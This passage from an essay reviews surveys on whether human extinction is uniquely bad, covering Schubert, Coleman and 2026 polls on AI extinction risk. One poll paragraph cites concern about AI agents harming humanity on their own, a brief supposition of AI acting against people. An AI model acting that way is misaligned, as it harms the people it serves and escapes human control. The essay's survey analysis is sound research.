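- Humanity recovers fully from the 80% catastrophe and then lives for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

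Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They gave only the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
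| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages exclude anyone who did not give the expected ranking, including 17% of the British control group. If everyone in the British sample were counted, the figures would still be about a fifth in the control group and two thirds in the group that read about a very good future.

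Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They chose the zebra and sterilisation versions because they expected people to feel less strongly about the immediate harm. The zebra result could also arise because people are used to thinking of animals as species. Someone may want zebras to keep existing for the same reason Sunstein gives for valuing a species of tiger, without caring how many zebras will ever live.

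The sterilisation version is close to Schell's example of a substance that ends humanity without killing anyone. Most people in both countries still thought the first difference was greater. They may have been thinking of the people who could no longer have children, since the first difference involves four times as many of them as the second. In the American sample, the rise from 19% to 29% narrowly missed statistical significance.

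### Reflection or leading questions?

Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about the question more carefully. In *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Warren (2019) goes a little further and describes the results as a sign of cognitive biases that reflection might help people overcome.

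Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Those with higher scores were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, with an odds ratio of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States (1 would mean no relationship). This is some evidence that reflection leads people to that view, but it does not prove it, because high scorers may also differ in other ways that affect the answer, such as education or an interest in philosophy.

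The reminder is also one-sided. It asks people to think about the future humanity would lose, but none of the five groups read the opposing argument that people who never exist lose nothing. A fairer test would give some participants one argument, some the other, and some both. If people who read both still moved towards Parfit's view, that would be much better evidence that reflection leads people to it.

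Nor does choosing the first difference show that someone has neglected the future. With 80% killed, the earlier calculation about Parfit's ranking becomes

(2r − 1)F > 4.8 billion,

where r is again the chance that survivors rebuild and F is the number of future lives. The control version gives no information about either. A participant who thought survivors had a 40% chance of rebuilding could count every future life in full and still correctly choose the first difference. The reminder mentions only a "possibility of recovery", so that participant would have no reason to change the answer.

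The version with the very good future removes this doubt by making recovery certain and the future long. On the total view, the second difference must then be greater. So the jump to 77% is what we would expect if many people already agreed with Parfit that a long, good future matters but doubted that it would follow. The jump does not show that people expect such a future, and in a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse.

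The wording has other effects that are harder to separate. It describes an end to nearly all human suffering, and only this version adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have been moved by that loss, as Scheffler would be, rather than by the number of happy lives. The 183 Americans surveyed were, on average, close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better.

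The people devoted to reducing existential risk had probably thought about extinction more than anyone else in the study. Of the 28 in their control group who gave the expected ranking, 24 agreed with Parfit. But the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups on existential risk, where many had probably already seen his argument. People who had rejected it would be less likely to join such groups. Schubert and colleagues think Parfit's judgment may be an important motive for work on existential risk. That is plausible, but the work may also strengthen the judgment.

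### How much priority people give to preventing extinction

People can believe that extinction is bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman and colleagues examined this distinction in five studies, four in the United States and one in China. About two thirds of participants in both countries said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither.

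American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues report from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The median Chinese estimate was 15%, though the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. Over 90% of the American participants thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

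But when the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. A 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths among people now alive, so this threshold is very high even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

In another study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. The table gives the average position of each.

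| Issue | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.6 |
| Poverty | 2.8 |
| Education | 3.5 |
| Homelessness | 4.2 |
| Law and order | 5.1 |
| Human extinction | 5.3 |
| Transportation | 5.9 |
| Car crashes | 6.7 |

Participants disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.7, the largest for any issue. If participants had spread their answers evenly from first place to eighth, it would have been about 2.3, so many of them must have ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

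Answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Coleman and colleagues mentioned no competing issues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority". But 71% of the same participants said the chance of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate for it to be the top priority. At least a third therefore gave contradictory answers, agreeing that it should be the top priority when their own numbers implied it should not. In the earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans on average rated funding work to prevent extinction as more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

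The median American participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11%. The 11% is fairly close to Jones's average for AI alone, although few participants had probably done a calculation like his.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by imagining a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely that risk would have to be to become society's highest priority, then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

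Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the destruction of the city, so by expected loss it should get the same priority at a chance 8,000 times smaller. The comparison lowered the median required chance of extinction by much less, from 20% to 9.5%. It had no detectable effect on how participants would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, including healthcare and education.

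In the second experiment, about half of 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected loss. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. Most learned the method, and 85% answered at least two of three practice questions correctly. But the trained group's priorities were almost identical to the untrained group's. The training did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%.

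Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have had fairly fixed priorities. Someone could also apply the method correctly and still put healthcare first if they counted only present people or doubted that extra money would do much to reduce the risk. The researchers did not ask in detail how much participants thought spending would achieve.

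Some results do not fit the idea that people's priorities are fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), participants who received no intervention averaged +0.5 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second. The experiments covered the same issues and took place only two months apart, yet this difference was far larger than the effect of the comparison or the training. It may have arisen because participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone.

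### AI extinction and other AI harms in 2026 polls

Between July 2022 and March 2024, Coleman and colleagues asked people about extinction from any cause. Pollsters asked about AI more directly in 2026, but none of the polls below repeats Parfit's comparison.

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans in September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. This second question compares two causes of harm, not extinction with smaller harms, because a person could also use AI to make a disease that killed everyone.

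Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an Associated Press-NORC poll from the same month. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People could give both goals the highest rating, so the poll cannot show which they would choose over the other.

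AI seems much less important to voters when they have to choose between issues. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Over nine tenths of those who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their top two. The "don't care" in the title is too strong, since a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first.

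YouGov made a broader comparison in February and March, asking Americans about technology in general. It found that 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. These figures don't show which outcome people think is worse, because a question about how concerned people are is ambiguous. As a commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out, on one reading the answer depends on how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who considers extinction the worst possible outcome but almost impossible may worry more about their privacy.

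Political identity may matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Views about how bad extinction would be probably didn't change that much among liberals alone. It seems more likely that liberals changed their minds about how probable extinction is, or came to feel differently about AI companies.

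### What a majority can decide

Majority opinion cannot settle whether Parfit is right. If future people matter as much as he believed, the people with the most to lose from extinction do not exist yet and cannot be surveyed. The surveys make it harder for supporters of his ranking to appeal to common sense. But the control question leaves people to guess what would follow the two wars, and his argument depends on that. Critics cannot claim public support either, because most participants agreed with him once they could assume that the survivors would have a long and happy future.

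Public opinion matters more when a government acts on people's behalf, since they pay for its policies and bear the risks it accepts. Some measures against extinction have public support that doesn't depend on Parfit's argument. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who care only about those now alive have good reason to agree.

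The public has given much less support to policies that mainly benefit future generations. For example, a government might move money from preventing disasters that would kill 80% of people to a refuge that would save only a few thousand from a disaster that killed everyone else. Supporters would have to persuade voters that the deaths of the last survivors would be the greater loss. In the 2019 experiment, 61% of the Americans who answered the question still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference, even after a reminder about humanity's long-term future.
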